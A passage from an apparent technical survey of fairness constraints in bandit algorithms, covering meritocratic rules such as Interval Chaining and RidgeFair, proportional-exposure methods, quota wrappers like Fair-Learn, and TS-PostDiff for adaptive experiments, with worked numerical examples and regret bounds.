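They prefer to limit how bad a violation can be, and they compare two ways to do this in a setting where each choice also changes the situation the algorithm faces next. In their example, n situations form a row. One action leads a step forward, and every other action leads back to the start. The algorithm learns only in the last situation whether going forward was worth it. An exactly fair algorithm has to choose at random until it gets there, which takes on the order of 2²⁰ steps, about a million, with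 two actions and 20 situations.

A tolerance of α lets the algorithm select a worse action with a probability up to α higher than that of a better one. With α = 0.1, the figure falls to about 27,000, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the row. Such a tolerance also becomes meaningless in an ordinary bandit problem with many arms. With a hundred arms, an equal share is 1%, so a tolerance of two percentage points lets the algorithm select each of fifty arms with probability 2% and never select the other fifty, even if the best arm is among them.

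Liu and colleagues add a similar tolerance, ε₂, to their smooth fairness rule. Their algorithm then needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε₂² initial pulls per arm, which doesn't depend on K, whereas the exact rule can require on the order of K².

A tolerance in quality helps much more. It lets the algorithm favor a worse action over a better one if the difference in quality is at most α. In the setting of Jabbari and colleagues, the learning time then becomes polynomial in the number of situations but remains exponential in how far ahead the algorithm has to plan.

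The same idea works for a bandit without contexts. With α = 0.1, the algorithm plays all arms with equal probability until every estimate is probably within 0.025 of the truth, then keeps the arms whose estimates are within 0.05 of the highest. If the estimates are that accurate, every arm it keeps is within 0.1 of the best, so any choice among them satisfies the relaxed rule and the algorithm can run UCB1 on them. With δ = 0.05, the first phase takes about 50,000 rounds for ten arms and about 700,000 for a hundred. On the ladder, FairBandits needs 125,000 and 190 million rounds before it removes its first arm.

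This relaxation removes protection from arms that are exactly or nearly as good as the best. If two sellers are equally good, the relaxed rule lets an algorithm give one all the views and the other none. Thompson sampling can come close to such a split between identical arms, and the exact rule prevents it. A tolerance of 0.1 might be harmless if the arms are drugs, but for sellers it would remove protection where competition is closest.

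## Choosing among individuals with different characteristics

FairBandits assumes that each arm has one fixed quality, but a lender chooses among different applicants in each round. The overlap rule still works if the algorithm predicts each applicant's quality from their file and puts a confidence interval around the prediction. The algorithm also has to rebuild the active set in every round for the new applicants.

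Joseph and colleagues mostly study linear predictions. Each applicant has d numerical features, such as income or a test score. The applicant's quality is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights are unknown.

### Why one formula for everyone can wrong a group

Suppose test scores run from 0 to 1. In a group that makes up 90% of past borrowers, many people have paid for tutors, and an applicant's quality is half their score. In the other group, quality equals the score. If scores have the same distribution in both groups, the best-fitting single line through zero for all the data predicts a quality of 0.55 times the score.

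| Applicant | Score | True quality | Prediction of the shared line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Smaller group | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The shared line ranks the wrong applicant first, and more data makes this worse because the intervals shrink around the wrong predictions until they separate. The algorithm then favors the worse applicant in every such round. The proof that the overlap rule is fair requires the intervals to contain the true qualities, which no amount of data can ensure if the formula has the wrong form.

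Joseph and colleagues therefore give each group its own weights in their first algorithm for this setting. The algorithm needs each individual's group as an input. It learns each group's weights only from that group's members, so predictions for a small group stay uncertain for longer.

### Interval Chaining

In the model for this algorithm, one applicant arrives from each of K groups in every round, and the algorithm picks one of them. In round t, Interval Chaining works as follows:

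1. With probability 1/t^(1/3), it picks one of the K applicants at random, all with the same probability, and skips the remaining steps.
2. Otherwise, it estimates each group's weights by ordinary least squares, using the members of that group it has picked so far and their rewards.
3. It predicts the quality of each of today's applicants from their features and their group's estimated weights.
4. It puts an interval around each prediction, with half-width

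 w = q × σ × √( xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x )

5. It finds the applicant with the highest upper bound and everyone chained to that applicant, and draws one of them at random with equal probabilities.

In the formula, x is the applicant's list of features, X is a table with one row of features for each earlier pick from the same group, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the rewards. The multiplier q comes from the normal distribution and is large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, all intervals contain the true expected rewards in all rounds.

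The random picks in step 1 ensure the algorithm keeps learning about every group, including one whose members rarely reach the top chain. They make up about 10% of rounds near round 1,000 and 1% near round 1,000,000. They don't violate fairness, since everyone has the same chance of being picked.

The square root in step 4 depends on how much the earlier picks reveal about this applicant. In one group from the discrimination simulation, 90% of members have the same value for both features. After 100 picks from this group, with noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error is about 0.14 for an applicant with features (0.8, 0.8) and 0.39 for one with features (0.8, −0.2). With two groups, 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, q is about 4.2, so the half-widths are 0.60 and 1.65. The wider interval helped applicants whose features differ under UCB, but Interval Chaining can give them at most the same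 chance as the others in the lottery.

Ignoring logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with T, Joseph and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

K^(3/2) × √(d/λ) × T^(2/3)

where λ is larger the more varied the applicants' features are. If two features almost always move together, λ is close to zero and the bound is weak. The other factors follow from the random picks. By round t, each group has had about t^(2/3)/K of them, so its intervals have a width of order √K/t^(1/3). A chain can contain K such intervals, and adding up K^(3/2)/t^(1/3) over T rounds gives K^(3/2) × T^(2/3).

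Like the proof for FairBandits, the fairness proof for Interval Chaining has a gap. It treats the estimated weights as normally distributed, which is correct when the choice of data doesn't depend on the rewards. Here the algorithm uses earlier rewards to decide whom to pick, so the data it gets depend on those rewards.

### RidgeFair

The later version of the paper replaces Interval Chaining with a family of algorithms called RidgeFair, whose intervals are valid for data collected in this way. RidgeFair uses one set of weights for everyone and doesn't need groups. Up to K applicants arrive in a round, in any mixture, and the meritocratic rule applies to every pair of them. (A designer can also apply the rule only to pairs from different groups, or only to protect the members of one group.)

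RidgeFair estimates the weights by ridge regression, which adds a constant γ of at least 1 to the diagonal of XᵀX. This pulls the estimated weights towards zero and makes the calculation possible even before the algorithm has any data. The half-width in round t is

w = √( xᵀ (XᵀX + γI)⁻¹ x ) × ( √(2d × ln((1 + t/γ)/δ)) + √γ )

where I is the identity matrix. The second factor takes the place of q × σ. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 7.3 at round 1,000 for two features and 15 for ten features, compared with 4.2 in the Interval Chaining example. The valid intervals are therefore much wider.

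RidgeFair can also pick several people at once, working through the chains from the top. Suppose a lender can make five loans, the top chain has three applicants, and the next has four. All three in the top chain get loans, and the algorithm picks two of the next four at random, so each of the four has a 50% chance. If the number of loans is unlimited, the algorithm accepts everyone chained to an applicant whose upper bound is above zero. With high probability, it then accepts every applicant with a positive expected reward, but it also makes many bad loans early on.

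The regret bound is of order d × K × m × √T, ignoring logarithms, where m is the number of people the algorithm may pick in a round. For one pick per round, the proof runs as follows:

1. Any member of the top chain can be worse than the best applicant by at most the sum of the widths of all intervals in the chain.
2. The algorithm draws uniformly from the chain, so this sum equals the size of the chain, at most K, times the average width of the interval it draws.
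3. Each draw teaches the algorithm something about the weights, and it learns most when the interval is wide. Over T rounds, the widths of the drawn intervals therefore add up to only about d√T.

The lottery adds the factor K, but a UCB algorithm needs only the third step because its loss in a round is at most the width of the interval it picks.

This scheme can handle separate weights for each group. The designer gives every applicant a list of d × K features, fills in the part for the applicant's group and sets the rest to zero. The bound for one pick per round then becomes d × K² × √T. With ten features and five groups, this bound is informative only after about 62,500 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

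Joseph and colleagues also measured how many people a UCB algorithm mistreats when it may accept any number of applicants. Ten applicants, each with two random features, arrived in every round. An applicant counted as mistreated if the algorithm rejected them and accepted someone with a lower expected quality in the same round. Over 10,000 rounds, UCB mistreated nearly 400 of the 100,000 applicants, or about 0.4%.

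### What happens as groups crowd together

The regret bound for Interval Chaining grows with the number of rounds, groups and features, and Joseph and colleagues varied each of these in simulations. As they added groups, regret rose slowly at first, then steeply, and then hardly at all.

A simple model shows how chains produce this shape. Suppose the applicants' qualities in a round are random numbers between 0 and 1, every prediction is exact, and every interval has a half-width of 0.1. Two applicants are then linked if their qualities differ by at most 0.2.

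| Groups | Average loss with a lottery in the top chain | Average loss with a lottery among everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

With few groups, the top chain usually contains only the best applicant or one other. With more groups, the applicants are closer together, so the chain extends further down the ranking. With 30 groups, it nearly always includes everyone, so the algorithm does no better than chance and adding more groups can barely increase the loss. In a real run, extra groups also leave fewer observations for each group, which widens the intervals and makes the chain grow sooner.

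### Infinitely many choices

The later version of the paper also covers decisions with a continuous range of options, such as how to divide a budget. An algorithm can't keep a separate interval for each of infinitely many options, but if quality is linear in the features, the best option always lies at a corner of the set, so FairGap only has to compare the top two corners. Until it can tell them apart, it draws from the entire set, including options that are plainly bad.

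Fairness can require giving a clearly good option and a clearly bad one equal chances. Suppose each option has two features between −1 and 1, and its quality is the first feature plus b times the second, where b is unknown and lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Then (1, −1) is clearly good and (−1, −1) is clearly bad. Two options that differ only in the second feature must have equal chances, since b could be positive or negative. The options (1, −1) and (0.95, 0) must also have equal chances, because the second is better if b is above 0.05. By the same reasoning, (0.95, 0) must have the same chance as (0.95, −1), which must have the same chance as (0.90, 0). Forty such steps, each lowering the first feature by 0.05, link the good option to the bad one.

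A fair algorithm therefore has to draw from the whole square, losing about 1 per round, until the data narrow down b. Joseph and colleagues show that, with the noise in their example, narrowing it down takes on the order of 1/ε rounds when b lies between −ε and ε. With a single feature the problem disappears, because only the sign of one weight matters and the loss from not knowing it is small when the weight is small.

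### "Knows what it knows" learning

The formula relating features to quality need not be linear. Joseph and colleagues linked fairness to an older model of learning, called "knows what it knows" or KWIK, to determine which kinds of formula a fair algorithm can learn in reasonable time. A KWIK learner receives examples one at a time. For each, it must either predict the value to within ε or answer "I don't know", and it sees a noisy version of the true value only if it gives the latter answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions must be accurate, and it may answer "I don't know" at most m times.

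Any KWIK learner can be turned into a fair algorithm. The algorithm runs one learner for each group. If any learner outputs "I don't know" for its group's applicant, the algorithm picks among all K applicants at random. If every learner makes a prediction, the algorithm puts an interval of ±ε around each one and draws from the top chain.

The regret has two parts. In rounds with predictions, the chain can cost up to 2Kε. In the other rounds, a learner gets its answer only if the algorithm happens to pick its applicant, which has probability 1/K. Each of the K learners can therefore force about K × m random rounds, or K² × m together. For linear formulas, a known KWIK learner has m of order d³/ε⁴. Choosing ε to balance the two parts gives regret of order

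T^(4/5) × K^(6/5) × d^(3/5)

With ten features and five groups, this bound becomes meaningful after about 16 million rounds, compared with 62,500 for RidgeFair. The general method is slow, but the rounds it needs grow only polynomially with the number of features.

Conversely, any fair algorithm with low regret yields a KWIK learner. To find an applicant's quality, the learner has the algorithm compare the applicant with imaginary rivals of quality 0, ε, 2ε and so on, one at a time. Suppose the algorithm would favor the applicant over a rival of quality 0.4, but would favor a rival of quality 0.5 over the applicant. Since the algorithm is fair, the applicant's quality must lie between 0.4 and 0.5. If the algorithm would treat the applicant and rivals of several different qualities equally, the learner answers "I don't know". The applicant can't be as good as all those rivals, so treating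 them equally loses reward, and an algorithm with low regret can't do it often.

So if a kind of formula is hard for every KWIK learner, it is hard for every fair algorithm too.

### Rules that require several features at once

Conjunctions are such a case. Suppose each applicant has d yes-or-no features and repays a loan exactly when they have every feature on some unknown list, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default.

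Now suppose that applicants arrive in order of how many features they have, starting with those who have none, and that everyone so far has defaulted. The next applicant is missing at least one feature. They will repay if the list contains exactly the features they have, but not if it contains all d features. The earlier defaults fit both possibilities, because no earlier applicant had all of this applicant's features. A KWIK learner must therefore answer "I don't know" for each of the 2^d − 1 incomplete combinations, which is more than a million for 20 features.

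A fair algorithm has the same problem when such an applicant competes with a rival of known quality. Whether the rival is sure to repay or sure to default, the applicant might be equally likely to repay, so the algorithm has to flip a coin. The coin flip loses 1/2 on average against one kind of rival and nothing against the other, so if each kind appears half the time, the average loss is 1/4 per round. With 20 features, the proof allows for about 524,000 such rounds and a regret of about 131,000.

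An algorithm without the fairness constraint has regret of order only K² × d, or 80 for two groups and 20 features if we ignore the constant. It starts with all d features on each group's list, so it predicts repayment only for applicants who have every feature. When nobody qualifies, it picks an applicant at random, and if that person repays, it removes from their group's list every feature they lack. Each such repayment removes at least one feature, so there can't be many of them. The algorithm is unfair because it chooses applicants it can tell will repay over others who would also repay.

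One observation reveals less about other people under a conjunction than under a linear formula. In a linear formula, d weights determine everyone's quality, so the algorithm can use the combinations of features it has seen to predict quality for new ones. Under a conjunction, a default shows only that the person lacked something on the list, so the algorithm learns little about anyone with a different combination. This is a worst-case result, which assumes that applicants arrive in the least helpful order and that the list could be anything.

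### Fairness for every context and every round

Joseph and colleagues let contexts arrive in any order, even the worst, and their rule protects only the people who actually appear. Zhang and Wang instead fix the arms, for example the creators on a video platform. Each round brings one context that all the arms share, such as a viewer's profile, drawn at random from a distribution that never changes. Under these stronger assumptions, their uniform rule also covers viewers who could have arrived but did not.

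They also assume that each arm is clearly the best for some share of viewers, so data on every arm keep coming in. They assume that near-ties are uncommon, meaning that the share of contexts in which two arms differ by less than ρ, without being tied, is at most proportional to ρ.

Their algorithm for linear rewards starts with random play for a number of rounds proportional to ln T. The estimates from this phase rule out arms that are clearly worse for the current viewer. If more than one arm remains, the algorithm compares them using all the data so far and draws from the arms chained to the best one, where two arms are linked if their predictions differ by at most

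ε_t = C × √(ln T / t)

for a constant C. The probability that the algorithm is ever unfair to any arm, for any viewer, is at most 1/T.

Zhang and Wang call the set of contexts in which the order of the arms remains unresolved the "Fairness-Induced Confusion Zone". Their lower bound uses an example in which the context x is a random number between −1 and 1. Arm 1 has an average reward of x, and arm 2 has an average reward of θ, an unknown constant, with noise of standard deviation 1. Arm 1 is better exactly when x is above θ, so the algorithm only has to learn θ.

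Suppose the run has a million rounds and, by round 10,000, the algorithm has pulled arm 2 about 5,000 times. The estimate of θ then has a standard error of 0.014. An algorithm without the fairness constraint picks the arm that looks better, so it picks the worse arm only when x falls between the estimate and the true θ. Its regret from these mistakes averages about 0.00005 per round.

A fair algorithm must meet a far stricter standard, because it may fail in only one run in a million. The proof shows that it must flip a coin for any x where, given the data, each of the two orders still has a probability of about 0.1% or more. These x lie within about 0.044 of the estimate and make up 4.4% of contexts. The coin flips reduce expected reward by about 0.0005 per round, roughly ten times as much.

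The zone shrinks slowly as data accumulate. Its width in round t is proportional to √(ln T / t), and so is the typical loss inside it. The regret in round t is therefore proportional to the product of the two, ln T / t. Since the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about ln T, the total regret is of order log² T. Without the fairness requirement, the regret in round t is of order 1/t, and the total is of order log T.

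### Smooth rewards

Many reward functions aren't linear. Zhang and Wang also allow any sufficiently smooth function. Write β for the degree of smoothness, with β above 1, d for the number of features, and α for a number up to 1 that is larger the rarer close contests are. Ignoring logarithms, the regret of their algorithm is of order

T^((β + d − αβ)/(2β + d))

This is the same rate that algorithms without the fairness constraint achieve, and it is the best possible when αβ is at most d. With β = 2 and α = 1, the rate is T^(1/3) for two features and T^(5/9) for five, or about 100 and 2,200 at a million rounds. This growth comes from the difficulty of learning a function of more features, since fairness adds only logarithmic factors.

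The algorithm divides the contexts into small cells and keeps a separate active set for each. Unlike a linear formula, it can estimate an arm's reward for one kind of viewer only from similar viewers, so if it rarely shows a creator to such viewers, it can't estimate how well that creator would do with them. An ordinary algorithm needs to identify only the best arm, but a fair one must justify every difference in selection probability, including differences among the other arms. Zhang and Wang handle this with an extra condition that an arm's shortfall must grow at a minimum rate as contexts move away from the region where the arm is best, unless its shortfall is tiny everywhere.

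### How the uniform guarantee fares in simulations

Zhang and Wang compared their linear algorithm with three standard algorithms, including a greedy one and a UCB-type one, on ten arms over 5,000 rounds. Its regret was similar in size to theirs, and it made far fewer unfair decisions. The pattern was the same in a test with data on 6,497 wines, in which a broker assigned each wine to one of three agents whose profits depended on its quality.

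These results don't test the theorem. The theorem requires a random phase whose length depends on several constants, and for ten arms the formula gives at least 340,000 rounds, far more than the 5,000 in the simulation. The algorithm in the simulation must have used smaller constants, so its low number of unfair decisions is an empirical result that the theorem doesn't guarantee. The simulations also counted unfairness only for the contexts that occurred, while the theorem covers every possible context. In the wine test, the count left out pairs of arms whose rewards differed by less than 0.01, although the theorem applies to those pairs too.

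### People who arrive at different times

All these rules compare options only within a single round, not two members of the same group who arrive on different days. Joseph and colleagues point out that this leaves room for discrimination. An algorithm could give a loan for certain to the day's best applicant when that person belongs to the majority, but hold a lottery when the best applicant belongs to a minority. This would satisfy the rule, because no one would be worse off than a less qualified rival in the same round.

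Interval Chaining can do this even if the designer doesn't intend it. Take again the group in which 90% of members have two identical features, now after 1,000 picks from it in a run of 10,000 rounds. A majority applicant with features (0.8, 0.8) and a minority applicant with features (0.8, −0.2) both have quality 0.8, but the half-widths of their confidence intervals are about 0.21 and 0.58. Suppose each faces, on different days, a rival with quality 0.2 and a half-width of 0.2, and all predictions are exact. The rival's interval runs from 0 to 0.4. The majority applicant's interval starts at 0.59, so this applicant always gets the loan, apart from the occasional random round. The minority applicant's interval starts at 0.22 and overlaps the rival's, so this applicant gets the loan only half the time.

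The difference fades as data accumulate, but the minority applicant's interval needs about 7.5 times as many picks to become as narrow as the majority applicant's. The 25-round runs used for the discrimination index were probably too short to show this difference, because with δ = 0.05 the intervals would still be so wide that nearly every round would select at random from all applicants.

The uniform rule of Zhang and Wang doesn't close this gap because it compares different arms for the same viewer. An algorithm can follow the rule and still choose one creator outright for some viewers and hold a lottery for other viewers, even if that creator leads by the same margin in both cases.

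## Softer rules for sharing choices among arms

Under the overlap rule, two arms have equal chances of being pulled while their intervals overlap, but once the intervals separate, the better arm can get every pull. Several other algorithms divide the pulls more gradually or reserve a share for every arm.

Suppose arms A and B both have a true success rate of 50%, but after 50 pulls each, A has succeeded 30 times and B 20. Chance alone produces a gap at least this large in about 6% of such pairs. FairBandits with δ = 0.05 gives A the confidence interval 0.23 to 0.97 and B the interval 0.03 to 0.77. Because these overlap, it selects each arm with probability 50%. Thompson sampling selects B with probability 2.4%.

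### Drawing a reward as well as a mean

Liu and colleagues modify Thompson sampling so that it draws a reward for each arm as well as a mean. For success-or-failure rewards, each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. It draws a success rate for each arm from the current belief, which starts at Beta(1/2, 1/2).
2. It simulates one success or failure for each arm at the drawn rate.
3. It chooses the arm whose simulated result is a success and breaks ties at random.
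4. It updates the belief about the chosen arm with the real reward.

With two arms, the selection probability has a simple form. An arm's simulated result is a success with probability m, the mean of the belief about it. A wins outright with probability m(A) × (1 − m(B)), B wins outright with probability m(B) × (1 − m(A)), and the two arms split the ties. This gives

π(A) = 1/2 + (m(A) − m(B)) / 2

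In the example, the belief means are 0.598 and 0.402, so B has a 40% chance of being chosen. More data at the same averages would barely change this split, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling would soon almost stop choosing B.

The two selection probabilities differ by exactly m(A) − m(B), which is also the total variation distance between the two simulated results. The algorithm therefore satisfies smooth fairness from the first round, but with respect to its beliefs about the arms rather than their true reward distributions. Liu and colleagues call this *subjective* fairness. In the example, B has the smaller chance of being selected even though A and B are equally good.

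Ordinary Thompson sampling is also fair only relative to current beliefs. Its 2.4% is the correct probability that B is the better arm, given the 100 results and a uniform starting belief, but someone who knew the true rates would see that B had merely been unlucky. It also breaks the smooth rule even by its own beliefs. If two arms have succeeded in 52% and 50% of 10,000 pulls each, it selects the first with probability 99.8%, although the distributions of their simulated rewards differ by only 0.02 in total variation.

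To be fair with respect to the true distributions, the algorithm needs accurate estimates before it acts on them. Liu and colleagues therefore add a phase of uniform exploration. While any arm has had C pulls or fewer, the algorithm chooses among all arms with equal probability, where

C = (2D + 1)² / (2ε₂²) × ln(2/δ)

and D is the largest total variation distance between any two arms, which is at most 1. The theorem then promises that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two arms' selection probabilities never differ by more than twice the distance between their reward distributions plus 2ε₂. For an extra allowance of 0.1 and δ = 5%, C is about 6,640 pulls per arm if D is 1. The real requirement is somewhat higher, because the proof sketch applies the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound to one arm at one sample size, while the promise covers every arm and every later round.

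A longer exploration phase makes later choices more accurate, but choices made during it depart from the split that calibrated fairness requires. With K arms, exploration adds fairness regret of order K²/ε₂², and the remaining rounds add order ε₂ × T. These two amounts balance when ε₂ is K^(2/3)/T^(1/3), for a total of order (KT)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. For ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 46,000, an average shortfall of about 0.05 per round.

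The weak point of calibrated fairness is its target, which can barely favor a good arm because success-or-failure rewards produce many ties. If one of ten arms succeeds 90% of the time and the other nine succeed 50% of the time, the best arm gets only 18% of the choices. The average reward stays at 0.57 however long the algorithm runs.

Liu and colleagues also study the case where the algorithm chooses two arms and sees only which did better. They assume that each arm has a quality v and that arm i beats arm j with probability v(i)/(v(i) + v(j)). An arm's chance of coming first among all arms is then its quality divided by the sum of all qualities, so calibrated fairness requires giving each arm exposure in proportion to its quality. Because the algorithm has to explore pairs, the fairness regret rises to order K^(4/3) × T^(2/3).

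### Exposure in proportion to merit

Wang and colleagues give two algorithms that aim to select each arm with probability proportional to its merit f(μ). Each algorithm estimates the means, computes the selection probabilities from those estimates, and draws an arm accordingly.

The Thompson sampling version, FairX-TS, draws its guesses of the arms' means from the current posterior. Suppose merit equals the mean and the draws are 0.55 for A and 0.42 for B. The algorithm then selects B with probability 0.42/0.97, or 43%. Averaged over all possible draws, B's chance is 40%.

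The UCB version, FairX-UCB, puts a confidence interval around each arm's average reward. Among all combinations of means inside the intervals, it finds the one whose proportional split has the highest expected reward and uses that split. This optimization problem is hard, and Wang and colleagues solve it only approximately.

Unlike UCB1, FairX-UCB does not always favor an uncertain arm. Suppose one arm's mean is almost certainly 0.8 and the other's confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5. If the second mean is 0.5, the split is 62/38 and earns 0.68 on average. If it is 0.1, the split is 89/11 and earns 0.72. FairX-UCB uses the value that gives the higher average, 0.1, and so selects the second arm 11% of the time, whereas the middle of the interval would give 27%. This may help explain why FairX-UCB earned more than FairX-TS in the experiments, partly by violating fairness more.

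Besides fairness regret, Wang and colleagues measure reward regret, which compares the algorithm's expected reward with that of the fair split. An algorithm that always plays the best arm has negative reward regret, so each measure is of little use without the other.

Ignoring logarithms, both algorithms have reward regret of order at most √(KT) and fairness regret of order at most (L/γ) × √(KT), where γ is the lowest merit any arm can have and L is the steepest slope of the merit function. For FairX-TS, these bounds are averages over arms whose means come from a normal distribution. For ten arms and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 3,200, compared with 46,000 for the bound of Liu and colleagues. In exchange, Wang and colleagues give up the guarantee of smooth fairness in each round.

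Wang and colleagues prove that if merit has no floor, or if there is no limit on how steep the merit function can be, then for any algorithm there is a problem on which its expected fairness regret is at least 0.015 × T. To see why a floor matters, suppose merit equals the mean and two arms succeed with probabilities 0.001 and 0.002. The fair split is 33/67, but after 1,000 pulls of each arm we expect one success and two successes, too few to estimate the ratio reliably. Steepness also makes the fair split hard to estimate. If merit doubles when the mean rises from 0.500 to 0.501, the algorithm needs about 250,000 pulls of an arm before the typical error of its average falls to 0.001.

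The bound can be very pessimistic. The experiments use f(μ) = exp(cμ), for which L/γ is c × exp(c) when means lie between 0 and 1, or about 218 for c = 4 and 220,000 for c = 10. With ten arms and c = 10, the bound would drop below the largest possible fairness regret, 2T, only after more than a hundred billion rounds. But an error of size ε in one mean changes the ratio of two arms' shares by a factor of exp(cε), wherever on the scale the mean lies, so the true sensitivity is closer to c.

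One experiment uses data on 2,417 yeast genes, with 14 gene classes as the arms. Each gene belongs to one or more classes. In each round the algorithm guesses a class for a random gene and gets a reward of 1 if the gene belongs to it. With c = 4, ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling already under-exposed many arms after 2,000 rounds. After two million rounds, they gave almost all pulls to class 11, although class 12 was only slightly worse. Both fair algorithms converged to the required split.

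A second experiment replays click logs from a Yahoo news page, with about 4.6 million events a day. Wang and colleagues tuned the algorithms on the first day's logs and tested them on the second day's. Their algorithms had far lower fairness regret than the ordinary ones, but the regret kept growing, probably because click rates changed over time and the algorithms assume constant rates. A simple greedy algorithm, which picks arms at random in the proportions that would be fair if its current estimates were correct, did almost as well as the two they designed.

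Under proportional exposure, a group's share also depends on how many arms it has. In the simulations of *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits*, arms from the minority group got little exposure under this rule because the majority group had many more arms. Group quotas raised the minority's exposure but lowered total reward.

When an algorithm can choose several arms per round and the number varies, the same relative bias produces a smaller shortfall in rounds with fewer slots. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* corrects for this by comparing the fraction of the available slots that an arm gets with the fraction it merits.

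### Guaranteed minimum shares

Patil and colleagues built a wrapper, Fair-Learn, that adds quotas to any bandit algorithm. If an arm has quota r and has been pulled N times before round t, its *debt* is r × (t − 1) − N. If any debt exceeds the tolerance α, Fair-Learn pulls the arm with the largest debt. Otherwise, the underlying algorithm chooses.

Suppose two arms each have a quota of one third and the underlying algorithm always prefers arm 1. With a tolerance of α = 0, Fair-Learn pulls arm 2 in round 2 and every third round after that. With α = 10, it first pulls arm 2 in round 32, and then every third round. The higher tolerance delays arm 2's pulls but doesn't lower its long-run share.

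The guarantee holds after every round and for every sequence of rewards, whatever the underlying algorithm does. It requires the quotas to add up to less than 1 and each quota to be below 1/(K − 1). The proof by Patil and colleagues divides the range of debts from α to α + 1 into K − 1 equal bands. An arm that misses a round moves up by at most one band, because its quota is smaller than a band. They show that the top band never holds more than one arm, the top two bands never more than two, and so on. Fair-Learn pulls the arm with the largest debt each time, so it pulls every arm before that arm's debt reaches α + 1. This is enough because the definition rounds quotas down to whole pulls. In a simulation with 12 arms, three of which had quotas of 30%, well above the limit of 1/11, the guarantee failed, although no arm fell behind by as many as two pulls.

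Quotas add no ordinary regret if the algorithm would have pulled the arm that often anyway. UCB1 pulls an arm with gap Δ at most about 8 ln T/Δ² times, or 11,000 times in a million rounds for a gap of 0.1. A 1% quota guarantees 10,000 pulls, which is within that limit. A 5% quota guarantees 50,000 pulls, which leads to a regret of 5,000 from this arm, and this regret grows in proportion to T. For the 5% quota to be harmless, α, the allowed shortfall from the quota, would have to be about 39,000 pulls. In simulations with ten arms and 5% quotas, regret likewise fell as α rose, and beyond a threshold it was as low as that of UCB1.

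Fair-Learn with UCB1 has far lower regret when it is measured against the best algorithm that meets the same quotas. Once T is large enough, this regret is at most about 4.3 times the sum of the arms' gaps and doesn't grow with T, because the quota pulls alone provide enough data to identify the best arm. An earlier version of the paper, *Achieving Fairness in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019), anticipates the criticism that this definition of regret was chosen to make the algorithm look good. The later version gives both kinds of regret.

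A quota does little for an arm that has already had more pulls than the quota requires. In the example, B has had 50 pulls in 100 rounds, 40 more than a 10% quota requires. The quota cannot force another pull of B before round 502, so the underlying algorithm may stop pulling B until then. Patil and colleagues observed a similar gap in a simulation with five arms and quotas of 1%. The second-best arm got only 9 pulls between rounds 5,000 and 15,000, although 1% of those rounds is 100. They leave the even spacing of pulls as an open problem.

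Minimum-exposure rules can also overlook unfair treatment in rare contexts, as Zhang and Wang remark. A video creator could get the full quota of views and still miss the viewers for whom their videos are the best choice.

Some experiments aim only to find the best arm quickly, regardless of the rewards along the way. For these, *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Russo and Vannella, 2024) proposes F-TaS, an algorithm with quotas. In each round, F-TaS treats its current estimates as true and computes the division of pulls that would identify the best arm soonest while meeting the quotas. It mixes in a little exploration, draws an arm at random according to the resulting proportions, and stops once the evidence for one arm is strong enough. With fixed quotas, each arm's expected share meets its quota in every round. This is weaker than Fair-Learn's guarantee, because an arm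 can still fall short in a particular run.

If the quotas reserve a share s of all pulls, the search takes at most about 1/(1 − s) times as long, because it can always spread the remaining pulls in the ideal proportions. In simulations with ten arms, quotas totaling 90% and a 10% chance of error, F-TaS took 259 rounds, the same as the unconstrained algorithm, when the large quotas went to arms that the search needed to sample anyway. It took 935 rounds when they went to the other arms. In the second case, the unconstrained algorithm left some arm 18.6 percentage points short of its quota on average, compared with 2.1 points for F-TaS. In a simulated mobile network where a base station chose which of ten phones to serve, the corresponding times were 458 and 137 rounds.

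### Flipping a coin when the arms look nearly tied

Experimenters have a statistical reason to avoid neglecting an arm, because a neglected arm leaves too little data for a reliable comparison. For experiments with two arms, Li, Nogas and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward*, propose TS-PostDiff. The experimenter sets a threshold c, below which a difference counts as small. In each round, the algorithm then does the following:

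1. It draws a value for each arm from the current beliefs.
2. If the two values differ by less than c, it chooses an arm by a fair coin flip.
3. Otherwise, it draws two new values and chooses the arm with the higher one.

The probability of a coin flip equals the probability, under current beliefs, that the two means differ by less than c. Step 3 uses fresh draws because the first pair is already known to be far apart, and reusing it would favor the apparent winner too strongly.

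Li and colleagues simulated an online course in which 785 students either saw a prompt to explain their answer or didn't. They set the threshold at 0.125 and averaged the results over 10,000 simulations.

| | Coin flips only | Thompson sampling | TS-PostDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives when the versions are equal | 5% | 13% | 7% |
| Chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 | 80% | 56% | 79% |
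| Students who get the better version, difference 0.10 | 393 | 678 | 541 |
| Students who get the better version, difference 0.20 | 393 | 746 | 698 |

TS-PostDiff detects a small difference almost as reliably as coin flips do, and when the difference is large it sends nearly as many students to the better version as Thompson sampling does. Li and colleagues compared it with two simpler remedies, one that adds a fixed share of coin flips and one that caps the selection probabilities. At matched false-positive rates, TS-PostDiff detected 92% of the true differences on average, against 87% and 84% for the simpler remedies, and earned slightly more reward.

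Making a fixed share of choices uniformly at random can considerably shorten an experiment that otherwise uses Thompson sampling. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, simulated a comparison of six messages to students before an exam. To detect differences with a probability of 80%, uniform assignment needed 906 students, Thompson sampling needed 4,186, and Thompson sampling with 30% uniform choices needed 1,338. The average scores out of 100 were 81.0 with uniform assignment, 82.5 with Thompson sampling, and 81.9 with the mixture.

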